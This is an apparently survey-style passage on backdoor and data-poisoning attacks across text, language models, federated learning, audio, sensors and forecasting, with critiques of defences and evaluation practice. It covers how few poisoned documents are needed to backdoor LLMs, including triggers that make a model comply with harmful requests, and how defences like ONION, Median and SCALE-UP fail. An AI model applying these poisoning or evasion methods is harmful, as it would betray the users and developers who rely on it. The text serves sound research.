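Later papers disagree about how well triggers based on structure or style work. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) describes them as stealthier but less effective than single words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes a trigger that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry, with a reported ASR above 90%. The choice of triggers has changed little, since *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still tests rare words, a fixed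 phrase and the structural trigger from *Hidden Killer*.

### Deleting the words that don't fit

Text consists of separate words, so a defender can delete one and see what changes. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this. For each word in an input, ONION calculates

$$f_i = \text{PPL}(s) - \text{PPL}(s \text{ without } w_i)$$

and deletes the word if the score is above a threshold. A stray "cf" makes a sentence much less probable, so its score is high. Across three datasets and five insertion attacks, ONION lowered the ASR by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one.

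In one experiment, they inserted a rare word into 912 negative reviews, and ONION removed it from 690 of them. The backdoored BERT labelled 18% of those 690 positive, and all 222 of the others. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were therefore on reviews where ONION had missed the trigger.

Some misses are hard to avoid. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one review and the ordinary word "soccer" scored 86.90 in another, so no threshold can delete "mb" and keep "soccer".

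*Hidden Killer*, by many of the same researchers, found that ONION lowered the rare word's ASR on SST-2 from 100% to 40.3% but the fixed sentence's only to 81.3%. This may be because deleting one word from "I watched this movie" leaves the other three in the review. The annotators had found the inserted sentence easier to spot than the rare word, so a trigger that people notice can still get past an automatic filter. ONION had almost no effect on the structural trigger, lowering its ASR from 98.2% to 98.0%.

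Translating each review into Chinese and back lowered the attack success rate to 49.9% for the rare-word trigger, but only to 91.6% for the structural trigger. It also lowered an unattacked BERT's accuracy by seven points.

ONION's results don't carry over to all kinds of text either. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION can't defend against the attacks on IMDb, whose reviews are much longer than SST-2's sentences. This may be because a trigger word changes the perplexity of a long text less. Suppose the word adds 10 to the sum inside the brackets of the perplexity formula. The average rises by 0.5 in a 20-word sentence, which raises perplexity by 65%, but by only 0.04 in a 250-word review, which raises it by 4%. ONION also has to run the language model once for each word it tests, so it takes longer on long texts.

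### Why a rare word is a good hiding place in federated learning

The early federated experiments on text used triggers that users might type on their own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a client. After one trigger, "pasta from Astoria is", the attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious".

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) uses the same phrase on Reddit posts, also tests on CIFAR-10 and tweets, and reports better results than Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack. Dao and colleagues changed only one word, making the phrase "pasta from Astoria tastes". Reusing one phrase makes the studies easier to compare but gives little evidence about other phrases. For example, a backdoor that uses a sentence about a more common subject might fade sooner, because more honest clients would be training on its words.

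Dao and colleagues' trigger for tweets has a different problem. It states the writer's ethnicity, and a sentiment model may associate such a statement with one of its labels even without being attacked.

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, looked for a trigger that would work in any text and last as long as possible. As in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word predictor, honest clients hardly change the embedding of a word they rarely use. The embeddings form a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Under plain averaging with m clients in a round, the row e for the trigger word changes by

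$$e_{t+1} - e_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\,\Delta_{\text{attacker}}$$

where Δ_i is the change that client i made to the row. With ten clients, a tenth of the attacker's change gets through, and later rounds do almost nothing to reverse it. In a model with BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries, the row for one trigger word is about 0.003% of the table.

A small convolutional image classifier has no such table. Its filters slide over every picture, so almost any honest client's data can change almost any filter. (There are exceptions. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the weights attached to corner pixels that are always zero would also stay unchanged.)

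The poisoned row has to keep working as the rest of the language model changes, so Yoo and Kwak's attacker trains it against several earlier versions of the shared model as well as the current one.

The target model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on SST-2 and on 20 Newsgroups, which has 20 topics. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. The experiments simulated small shares of attackers by letting one attacker take part at fixed intervals, about once in 100 rounds for a share of 0.1%. On SST-2, that share produced an attack success rate above 90% after 200 rounds, so roughly two malicious updates had planted a lasting backdoor. On 20 Newsgroups, the attack needed a share of about 0.3%.

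Changing the whole embedding table instead of only the trigger's row weakened the attack and lowered accuracy on clean inputs. This supports the paper's explanation, because every honest update can alter a backdoor that depends on the rows of common words.

The same property also helps the defender, because most clients send a change of about 0 for the trigger word's row, so the median is also about 0. In Yoo and Kwak's tests, Median blocked the attack until the share of attackers reached about 20%, but it made aggregation four to five times slower. Multi-Krum also worked when the share was below 10%, but it lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Limiting the size of each update barely affected the final ASR, since the attacker changes so few weights.

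Median did little against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10 in Dao and colleagues' tests, or against CACTUS on text in Feng and Stiller's. CACTUS's text trigger uses ordinary words about sources and evidence, so honest clients probably update the same weights as the attacker. Median doesn't always work on text, and it seems to work here because the trigger word is rare.

Yoo and Kwak also tried attacks from image research. When they scaled up the whole update, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done, the model learned neither the main task nor the backdoor. They suspect that transformers are more sensitive to such scaling. However, Dao and colleagues later got an ASR above 95% on two text models with scaled-up updates, so the failure may be specific to the network or the implementation. In Yoo and Kwak's tests, the distributed attack faded between malicious rounds, which came only about once in ten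 rounds.

They distinguish their trigger from semantic backdoors such as the one in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which target a subset of naturally occurring inputs. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, hide the backdoor in weights that change little during training, a method that applies to networks in general. They tested it on ten language and vision tasks and report that it can double a backdoor's durability. Dao and colleagues found that the Neurotoxin code reuses its poisoning data for testing, which is a reason to treat its reported success rates with caution.

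### A few hundred documents in a large language model

Image papers usually report the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. On a dataset of fixed size, such as CIFAR-10, that percentage converts directly to a number of examples. Training sets for language models vary enormously in size, so an attack that needs 1% of the data is very different from one that needs 500 documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so the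 largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds and also varied the amount of text for the two smaller models, which made 72 models in total.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Koffas and colleagues' reliable attack on CIFAR-10 used 300 images, a rate of 0.6%. At that rate, an attack on the 13-billion-parameter model would use roughly 930,000 documents of this length.

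Souly and colleagues also tested a different attack goal, which was to make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their percentage. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a training batch. They suspect that the number of training steps containing poison also matters.

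Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the same pattern.

In Manoj and Blum's theorem, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs also doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it rises with the complexity of the model family. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks on models of very different sizes needed about the same number. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by extra clean text.

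The experiment tested only three document counts, so the "near-constant" minimum could still differ between models, for example 110 documents for one and 240 for another. The similar training curves at 250 and 500 documents make a large difference less likely. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. An attack that makes a model misuse a tool in a particular situation might need more documents.

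The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted this way survives the safety training that normally follows. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how fast depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

Few of the image experiments in earlier sections change the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, so they can't show whether that number matters more than the percentage for images. The results in *Hidden Killer* hint that the number matters for text classifiers. When BERT received further clean training after a 30% poisoning rate, the structural trigger's ASR was 91.5% on SST-2 and 99.5% on AG's News, which had about 15 times as many poisoned examples. Qi and colleagues suspect that abstract triggers need more data, though the two datasets also differ in task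 and number of classes.

### Measuring success when the output is free text

The usual formula for attack success rate (ASR) measures how often the model's label equals the attacker's target. It still works for next-word prediction, where Dao and colleagues only have to check one word, but it is harder to apply to a model that writes a headline.

Yoo and Kwak attacked BART, a model that writes text, on news headline generation. They chose a fake nine-word headline as the target and measured success by exact match, which counts only perfect copies, and ROUGE, which measures the overlap between the output and the target. With 3% malicious clients, exact match was 0.63 and ROUGE was 0.81. With 5%, they were 0.85 and 0.98. A headline with eight of the nine words right would probably satisfy an attacker spreading a false story, but it would score 0 on exact match and about 0.89 on the simplest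 version of ROUGE.

Researchers also still use exact match for newer models. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines backdoor success as an output equal to the target, even though the survey covers models that transcribe speech or answer in sentences. By this definition, a transcript that contains the attacker's command and one misspelt word counts as a failed attack.

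If the target is a kind of behaviour, there may be no reference text to compare with. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, counted an average rise above 50 as a success, and got more than 200. That average doesn't show how often the attack worked, because it could mean a rise of 200 for every prompt, or 400 for half of them and none for the rest. It therefore can't be compared directly with a 98% ASR on film reviews.

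The switch to German could be measured by counting the outputs that changed language. For harmful requests, another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the attacked model had complied, so GPT-4o's mistakes affect the attack success rate (ASR).

A more general version of the ASR needs a test J that returns 1 if the output shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{text}} = \Pr\left[J(f(T(x))) = 1\right], \qquad \text{control rate} = \Pr\left[J(f(x)) = 1\right]$$

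The control rate partly replaces the condition that excludes the target class. If a model already answers 10% of harmful requests without the trigger, an ASR of 30% shows a smaller effect from the trigger than it would with a control rate of 0%. Running the triggered prompts through an unattacked model would also show whether the trigger makes the behaviour more likely even without the attack. These models often choose words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

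Souly and colleagues also measure near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when an input contains a similar but incorrect trigger. If this is low, the model may have learned to react to any odd phrase. It stayed high in their attacks. The same test would work for images or sound, using a slightly different patch or tone.

### Triggers that cross from one input type to another

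In models that accept images or sound as well as text, a backdoor planted through one type of input might act through another. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, chart which type of data attackers alter and which type is affected. The chart includes backdoor attacks on text through audio, images and video, and on images and video through text. It lists no backdoor that affects audio through another type of data.

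Many of these entries describe something weaker than an attack crossing from one type of input to another. For example, Kapoor and colleagues count background noise that changes a speech recogniser's transcript as an attack on text through audio. The trigger is sound in both training and use, and only the output is text. Similarly, they cite work by Han and colleagues in which audio or video attacks changed the outputs of models for visual question answering and audio-visual speech recognition.

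Nightshade, another attack in the survey, comes closer to a test across input types. It poisons the images used to train a model that generates images from text prompts, so a text prompt later triggers the effect of the altered images. But such a model trains on images paired with captions, and the attacker can rely on the link between them. A stricter test would plant the backdoor using altered examples of only one input type, then try to trigger it through another.

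The connector attack by Wang, Bai and colleagues passes this test, but only with perturbations that the attacker computes using a copy of the encoder. Their result doesn't show whether a plain trigger would also pass.

Whether a backdoor can cross between text and images may depend on whether its trigger means anything. A model that represents both in a shared space learns to place the word "umbrella" near photographs of umbrellas, so a backdoor planted with the word might also respond to a photograph. The string "cf" has no matching picture, and a small white square has no obvious name. If meaning does matter, tests with these standard triggers would underestimate how easily a backdoor can cross.

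## Attack studies made on sound and sensor data

Unlike typed text, a sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone before it reaches a model, and all three change it. Most audio attacks avoid this problem by adding the trigger to the recording with software, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *STEP*. The success rates of these attacks therefore apply to an attacker who can edit the victim's audio files.

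### A tone above human hearing

In an early exception, *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) used a 21 kHz tone, just above the range of human hearing, as the trigger. They trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM on ten-word and 30-word versions of Speech Commands, and ran each experiment 15 times. The dataset's recordings have 16,000 samples per second, too few to represent a 21 kHz tone, so they first converted the recordings to 44,100.

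Both convolutional networks gave the target word almost every time when 200 training recordings were poisoned (about 1.5% of the ten-word training set and 0.5% of the 30-word one), even when the tone lasted only 20 milliseconds. With long tones, 20 poisoned recordings were enough for a high attack success rate. The LSTM was harder to attack. Splitting a short tone into five pieces spread across the recording made the attack more effective against the LSTM and the smaller convolutional network.

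The conversion probably gave the attacker an advantage. It adds no sound above the old limit of 8 kHz, so every clean training file was practically silent around 21 kHz. According to Wang, Kundu and colleagues' theory, this silence makes a trigger there easy to learn. Files recorded at 44,100 samples per second would contain some noise at these frequencies, but the study includes no such dataset for comparison.

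Koffas and colleagues also put a backdoored model into an Android app and played a one-second tone to a phone, 15 times at each distance. In a silent room, home-cinema speakers set off the backdoor more than 80% of the time from up to 1 metre away. A laptop worked well only when it was right next to the phone. When somebody spoke a command during the tone, the backdoor failed because the tone was much quieter than the voice.

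Only the test with speech shows whether the trigger can override a real command. When played in silence, the tone acts as an inaudible command, which could still be useful to an attacker but doesn't change how the system interprets a user's words. Koffas and colleagues expect the attack to work better with stronger equipment, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

### Why inaudible is not the counterpart of invisible

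A faint pattern in an image file can be invisible to people and still reach the model intact, because the file stores it in the same pixels as everything else. A sound is inaudible mainly if it is very quiet or outside the range of human hearing, and engineers design speech equipment around that range. A 21 kHz sound, which is too high for people to hear, reaches the model only if the speaker can produce it, the microphone can pick it up, and the software keeps more than 42,000 samples per second. The usual rate for speech recognisers is 16,000, although Koffas and colleagues note that popular public services accept higher rates.

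The defender can also destroy the trigger by filtering out everything above 20 kHz, with no change that a human listener could hear. No equally simple filter exists for faint image patterns, which can share frequencies with the details that a classifier needs.

Another type of ultrasonic attack gets around the sampling limit by exploiting a flaw in microphones. A microphone's output y isn't perfectly proportional to the incoming sound x, and a simple model of this is

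$$y = a x + b x^2$$

If x consists of two equally loud tones at frequencies f₁ and f₂, the squared term produces a new tone at f₁ − f₂. For example, inaudible tones at 25 and 27 kHz would leave a 2 kHz tone in the recording, and that tone survives conversion to 16,000 samples per second. *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023) describes hidden voice commands that work this way from 12 feet (3.7 metres). These commands require special ultrasonic transducers and, for longer distances, a large and powerful speaker.

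*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) mentions a backdoor attack based on the same effect. The attack's poisoned training files contain the sound that the microphone would record, rather than the ultrasound. Someone checking those files might therefore hear the trigger, even though nobody in the room would hear the attack.

More recently, Wang and colleagues re-ran an ultrasonic attack on speech recorded at 16,000 samples per second and reported an attack success rate of 100%, but they don't explain how recordings at that rate can contain an ultrasonic tone. If software generates a 21 kHz tone at that rate without filtering, the samples are identical to those of a 5 kHz tone, which people can easily hear. The attack may therefore have worked with an audible trigger, unless the team first converted the recordings to a higher sampling rate.

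### Guitar effects, echoes and delays

*Pmeta-TLA* (2026) observes that speech triggers made of added noise mostly imitate image attacks. Other triggers change the speech itself, such as its pitch or rhythm, so there is no separate sound to remove.

In *Going In Style*, Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022) ran spoken commands through digital guitar effects. They combined effects such as pitch shift, distortion, chorus and reverb into six styles and trained 432 backdoored models on the 30-word version of Speech Commands. The attack success rate reached 96% with up to 1% of the training data poisoned, and a few dirty-label attacks exceeded 50% with only 0.1% poisoned.

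Two of the six styles also worked as clean-label attacks. Since a style alters the whole recording, this result supports the idea that the clean-label attack in the 2023 comparison failed on speech because its tone was too short.

The effects were noticeable, though. In a study with 30 listeners, people recognised 95% of the original words but between 45% and 89% of the altered ones, depending on the style. Models without a backdoor also misclassified between 43% and 70% of recordings altered with one of the most effective styles, a louder signal with a high-pass filter and a phaser.

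This figure counts mistakes that lead to any wrong word, so it is not the trigger-only rate. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the other 29 words, at most about 2.4% of recordings would get the attacker's word by accident, and the backdoor would account for nearly all of an ASR of 96%. A user whose commands fail half the time might still notice the effect.

The results varied considerably with the dataset. In speaker identification tests of two styles, the attack success rates were 41% and 77% on 24 speakers from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, but 90% and 99.5% on an easier set of five speakers. The TIMIT experiment used only 240 clips, so if the team kept its usual split and poisoning rate, only one or two training clips carried the trigger. None of these experiments used a loudspeaker, and an attacker would have to alter a person's speech before it reached the microphone,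 perhaps by playing back a processed recording.

In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) use a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others. In the ideal case, it leaves the strength of each frequency over the whole recording unchanged. They tested it on speaker identification with three networks and two datasets, using 251 speakers each from LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and VoxCeleb1 (interviews and other media). The attack success rate was above 94% for all six combinations of network and dataset, with a mean of 97.0%.

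The phase-based trigger survives in the two of the three networks that take spectral features as input, although these features might be expected to remove it. This is probably because they describe short frames, not the whole recording. As a hypothetical example, suppose such a filter has ten sections in a row, each with a pole radius of 0.9. Each section delays its central frequency by about 19 samples, so the ten together delay it by about 190 samples, or 12 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. If a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, some of the energy moves into the next frame, where the network can detect it. Whether a phase trigger survives can therefore depend on how long its delays are. Xiong and colleagues also played their trigger through real speakers and found that its success varied with the acoustic conditions and the network.

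### What came out of the loudspeaker

Over-the-air tests use different kinds of audio, which affects how much we can conclude from them. An attacker controls the balance between speech and trigger when playing a complete altered recording, but not when playing a trigger while someone else is talking.

Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than the earlier studies, then played complete recordings of triggered speech in a meeting room and re-recorded them with three phones. They had only ten recordings for each combination of attack, task and phone. An attack that works 74% of the time would still succeed in ten out of ten attempts about 5% of the time, so their scores of 100% are less certain than they look.

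Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, tested the harder case, in which the speech and the trigger come from two loudspeakers on opposite sides of a microphone, each 1 metre away. The main trigger is a siren. They attacked HuBERT and WavLM, general speech models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The attacker retrains a published model on about 115 hours of speech, and half the recordings in every batch contain the trigger, so the poisoning rate is not comparable to those in the other studies.

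| Trigger | Task | What the speakers played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 kHz tone | Ten spoken commands | Tone alone in a silent room | ASR above 80% up to 1 m (home-cinema speakers) |
| 21 kHz tone | Ten spoken commands | Tone while a person spoke | Backdoor failed |
| Audible tone | Speaker identity; commands | Complete triggered recording | ASR 100%; 90% |
| Everyday sound | Speaker identity; commands | Complete triggered recording | ASR 100%; 100% |
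| Room echo | Speaker identity; commands | Complete triggered recording | ASR 100%; 93% |
| Siren | Transcription | Speech and siren from separate speakers | Word error rate 83% |

The siren attack has no target label, because the attacker doesn't know what task a developer will choose. Yun and colleagues therefore measure how much the trigger worsens performance on each task. For transcription, they use the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

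On digital files, the siren raised the backdoored model's WER from 11.5% to 99.9%. When the siren was played over the air in a room, the WER was 82.7%. An unattacked model also did worse in the room, with a WER of 15.3% on speech alone and 24.8% with the siren. On digital files, the siren had raised that model's WER by only 2.6 percentage points. So the backdoor accounts for roughly 58 of the 82.7 points, and the claim that the siren is harmless to ordinary models is weaker in a room than on digital files. The siren was about as loud as the speech in the room test, while in most digital tests the speech had ten times the siren's power.

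Their tests with quieter sirens partly support Flynn and colleagues' finding that a strong training trigger can make a backdoor less sensitive to a weak one. When the siren in use had a hundredth of the speech's power, a model trained with an equally quiet siren had a WER of 93.4%, while a model trained with one ten times as powerful had a WER of 53.7%. With the louder siren in use, the first model had a WER of 88.2% and the second 98.4%. On speaker verification, however, the model trained with the louder siren made more errors at every volume they tried, so training with a quiet trigger isn't the best choice for every task, even when the attacker expects to use a quiet one.

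Yun and colleagues also tried four natural sounds on nine tasks, and all four reduced performance. The best result for defenders came from heavy retraining on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech, which brought the word error rate under attack below 20%. Few developers outside speech recognition have that much labelled audio, and many choose a ready-made model to avoid such training.

### Triggers that occur without the attacker

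In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2022), Xin, Lyu and Ma used everyday sounds as triggers and reached an attack success rate of nearly 100% with 5% of the data poisoned. They point out that such a sound can set off the backdoor whenever it occurs nearby. The attacker therefore doesn't have to be there to play it, but accidental discovery is also more likely. Yun and colleagues reduced that risk by using a beep followed by a bark, which raised the word error rate to 81.9%. The rate stayed at 12.5% when the two sounds were played in the wrong order.

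Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, use a particular person's voice as the backdoor trigger. Their attacker fine-tunes a speech model to transcribe everyone normally except one target speaker, for whom it outputs "I am hacked". The main target was the actress Judi Dench. For training, they used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of a cloned voice, and they tested the attack on real recordings from other sessions.

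The attack worked on 90.2% of her clips with Whisper-medium and 97.0% with Parakeet, two speech recognisers. Whisper's result had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across three training runs. This attack only requires the target to speak, whereas in earlier voice-based attacks the attacker had to convert the speech before the model received it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) cites one of those earlier attacks, with a reported attack success rate of 99.94% at 1% poisoning.

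Results differed on other speech datasets. In the smaller version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, the backdoor wrongly fired on 0.3% of clips from LibriSpeech, 26% from FLEURS, and 3.8% from other speakers in VoxCeleb2, the dataset that also supplied Dench's voice. Whisper had no false alarms on FLEURS, but its WER there rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Testing only on LibriSpeech, which was part of the training data, would have missed both problems.

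A voice trigger also evades defences that look for a foreign sound. *Hidden in Plain Sound* used environmental sounds as triggers against Whisper, and Krčo and colleagues note that voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, can mitigate that attack. Such detection can't remove a trigger that is itself speech. Fine-tuning on clean data did remove their voice-triggered backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice made the backdoor fire less often until the attacker adapted to that defence.

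### How volume control disables an image defence

Wang and colleagues also tested four existing detectors on seven audio attacks. One detector, SCALE-UP, comes from image research. It multiplies an input by several factors and flags the input if the model's answer stays suspiciously stable. On LibriSpeech speakers, its AUC was 50%, the same as guessing.

They attribute this to preprocessing. Many audio models first divide a recording by its own loudness, here written as r(x), so multiplying it by a factor c makes no difference:

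$$\frac{c\,x}{r(c\,x)} = \frac{c\,x}{c\,r(x)} = \frac{x}{r(x)}$$

SCALE-UP's AUC was above 98% on a speaker-verification system without this preprocessing step. That system also used a different network, dataset and attack, but the algebra makes the explanation convincing. The failure therefore comes from the preprocessing step, not from the use of sound, and an image model that adjusted every picture's contrast in a similar way could also defeat SCALE-UP.

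Wang and colleagues give a weaker explanation for the failure of another detector, NEO, which hides one short piece of the input at a time and was also no better than guessing on sound. They say that triggers such as echoes affect the whole recording, so hiding 100 milliseconds doesn't remove them. But NEO also failed on the added tone and the everyday sound, which they describe as localised.

### Movement sensors and radar

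An activity recogniser labels a window of movement data as walking, sitting or falling. An attacker who edits the data file can use any pattern of numbers as a trigger, but a physical trigger has to come from a movement or an object. For example, the wearer could tap a watch twice, or an attacker could attach a small vibrating motor to it. The sampling rate also limits physical triggers, because a sensor with 50 readings per second can't represent anything above 25 Hz. The vibration of a 170 Hz motor would either be filtered out or appear in the data as a 20 Hz vibration.

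Radar detects people by the signal they reflect, so the natural trigger is a reflective object worn on the body or placed in the room. A small object's reflection weakens with the fourth power of its distance from the radar, making it 16 times weaker at 4 metres than at 2. The reflection also depends on the object's angle, so a reflector that triggers the backdoor when its wearer faces the radar may fail when the wearer turns around.

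A fair test needs people whose data was not used in training. Otherwise, the model may have linked the trigger to one person's gait or one position on the wrist. Splitting the windows at random doesn't guarantee that the test people are new to the model. If neighbouring windows overlap by half and 20% of windows go into the test set, a test window has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of sharing readings with at least one training window. Testing on new people matters even more under federated learning, because the attacker usually has only its own device's data and needs the backdoor to work on other people's data.

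### What counts as success in forecasting

Forecasting models predict numbers, such as electricity demand for the next three hours, so an attacker has no target class to choose. In *BackTime* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues attack models that forecast several linked series at once. When the trigger appears in the recent readings, the forecast is supposed to follow a pattern the attacker chose.

Suppose the pattern is p and the model predicts H future values, ŷ. The average distance between them is

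$$d(\hat{y}, p) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |\hat{y}_h - p_h|$$

A success rate then needs a tolerance ε:

$$\text{ASR}_{\varepsilon} = \Pr\left[\, d(f(T(x)), p) \le \varepsilon \;\middle|\; d(y, p) > \varepsilon \,\right]$$

Here y is what would have happened without the trigger. The condition excludes cases where the true future already resembled the attacker's pattern, just as the ordinary formula excludes the target class.

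If the attacker wants a forecast of 70 megawatts for each of three hours and the model predicts 75, 78 and 72, the predictions miss the target by an average of 5 megawatts. The attack succeeds if the tolerance is 5 megawatts but fails if it is 4. Whether 5 megawatts is a small error depends on the data, since demand might normally vary by 50 megawatts in one town and by 3 in another. Comparing results across datasets therefore requires either setting the tolerance relative to each dataset's normal variation or reporting results for several tolerances.

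The trigger-only rate is especially important in forecasting, because a trigger changes the recent readings that a good forecast depends on. The simplest forecasting method repeats the last reading, so if an attacker sets that reading to 70, the method predicts 70 without any backdoor. A forecasting study should therefore give the triggered series to an unattacked model and measure the distance to p again.

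Attack attempts are also harder to count in time-series data. If a model's input is the last 24 hourly readings and the trigger lasts three hours, the complete trigger is in the input for 22 consecutive forecasts. These are not 22 independent attacks, and an attacker may care about only one of them. Test data should also come from a later period than the training data, since a dip that was rare in summer may be normal in winter.

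Poisoning also works differently for a forecaster, because its training labels are later values of the same series. To teach the model a false forecast, the attacker has to change the values that follow the trigger, and those altered values become inputs a few hours later. This largely removes the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label attacks.

### Network traffic and device monitoring

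Intrusion detectors for home devices often learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything else. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) shows how to attack such a detector when it is trained with federated learning. The attacker controls some of the devices that a client monitors, but not the client itself, and has them send small amounts of malicious traffic during training so that the shared model learns to accept it as normal.

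The malicious traffic itself acts as the trigger, so there may be no patch or tone to add. Malware can delay its packets or pad them with extra data, but unlike an altered image file, the altered traffic still has to follow the network protocol and do the malware's job. A pattern that makes the detector accept the traffic is useless if it stops the malware from working. Feng and Stiller's device attack, which shifts measurements towards their normal values, needs the same check, since the malware would have to produce those measurements while running.

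For this task, the ASR is the share of malicious traffic that the attacked model accepts as normal, and it has to be compared with the share that an unpoisoned model misses. If the unpoisoned detector already misses 40% of an unfamiliar kind of malware, an ASR of 60% means the poisoning added 20 percentage points. This baseline can differ greatly between devices. A thermostat may send a few similar messages an hour, which makes malware easy to spot, while a camera's traffic depends on what is moving in front of it. The baseline can also change over time, because a software update may alter a device's normal traffic, which the detector must then relearn.

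## What an evaluation must include before a claim of general effectiveness is credible

A defence that removes patches from small photographs may fail on echoes, on paraphrases or even on another image dataset. A paper that calls its method effective in general therefore has to justify the step from its test data to everything else. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) writes that step as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

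A measured score supports a conclusion only under certain assumptions. Researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw, then list the assumptions it depends on, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to fit that evidence. For the claim "this defence protects federated models", the assumptions include that the test data resemble the data encountered in deployment, that the attack was strong, and that the score reflects the backdoor rather than some other effect.

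### What happened when researchers checked other benchmarks

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, further trained 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on each of six image datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. For the networks above 70% on ImageNet, they fitted a line to estimate how much scores on these datasets change as ImageNet accuracy rises. The measures differ, but all scores run from 0 to 100.

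| Dataset | Gain for every 10 points gained on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Skin cancer | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 |

The retina scans left room for improvement, so the flat line there doesn't mean the dataset was too easy. The winner of a public contest scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors, while Fang and colleagues' best entries scored 0.896. More varied colours and angles in the training images could add 0.03, but using networks that did better on ImageNet didn't improve the score.

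An earlier study had found consistent gains on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues traced all 12 and found that they had come from the web, like ImageNet itself. Twelve datasets from one kind of source may therefore say little more about other sources than a single dataset would. The same worry applies to a backdoor paper that tests CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which both consist of web photographs of objects. (Fang and colleagues measured accuracy, not security, and never left images, so their result is a warning and not a direct test.)

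Security research has similar problems. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading conferences, on subjects such as malware and network intrusion, for ten pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. In 90%, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem, and in 73%, the researchers had at least partly used information in training that they wouldn't have in practice.

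They also measured the effect of one of these pitfalls. They trained a detector of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The web address of Google Play was one of the detector's five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

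Newer benchmarks for language models have some of the same gaps. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues found that 160 of the benchmark papers they reviewed compared their results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 294 didn't. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they also found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A protocol

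| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the scope of the claim before the experiments | A claim that widens after good results |
| Use at least two datasets and two networks per modality | Mistaking a quirk of one dataset or network for a property of the modality |
| Include triggers native to each modality | Testing only imitations of the image patch |
| Report the trigger-only rate and clean accuracy | Mistaking a confusing trigger for a backdoor, or a broken model for a repaired one |
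| Repeat the runs and give intervals | Ranking methods by luck |
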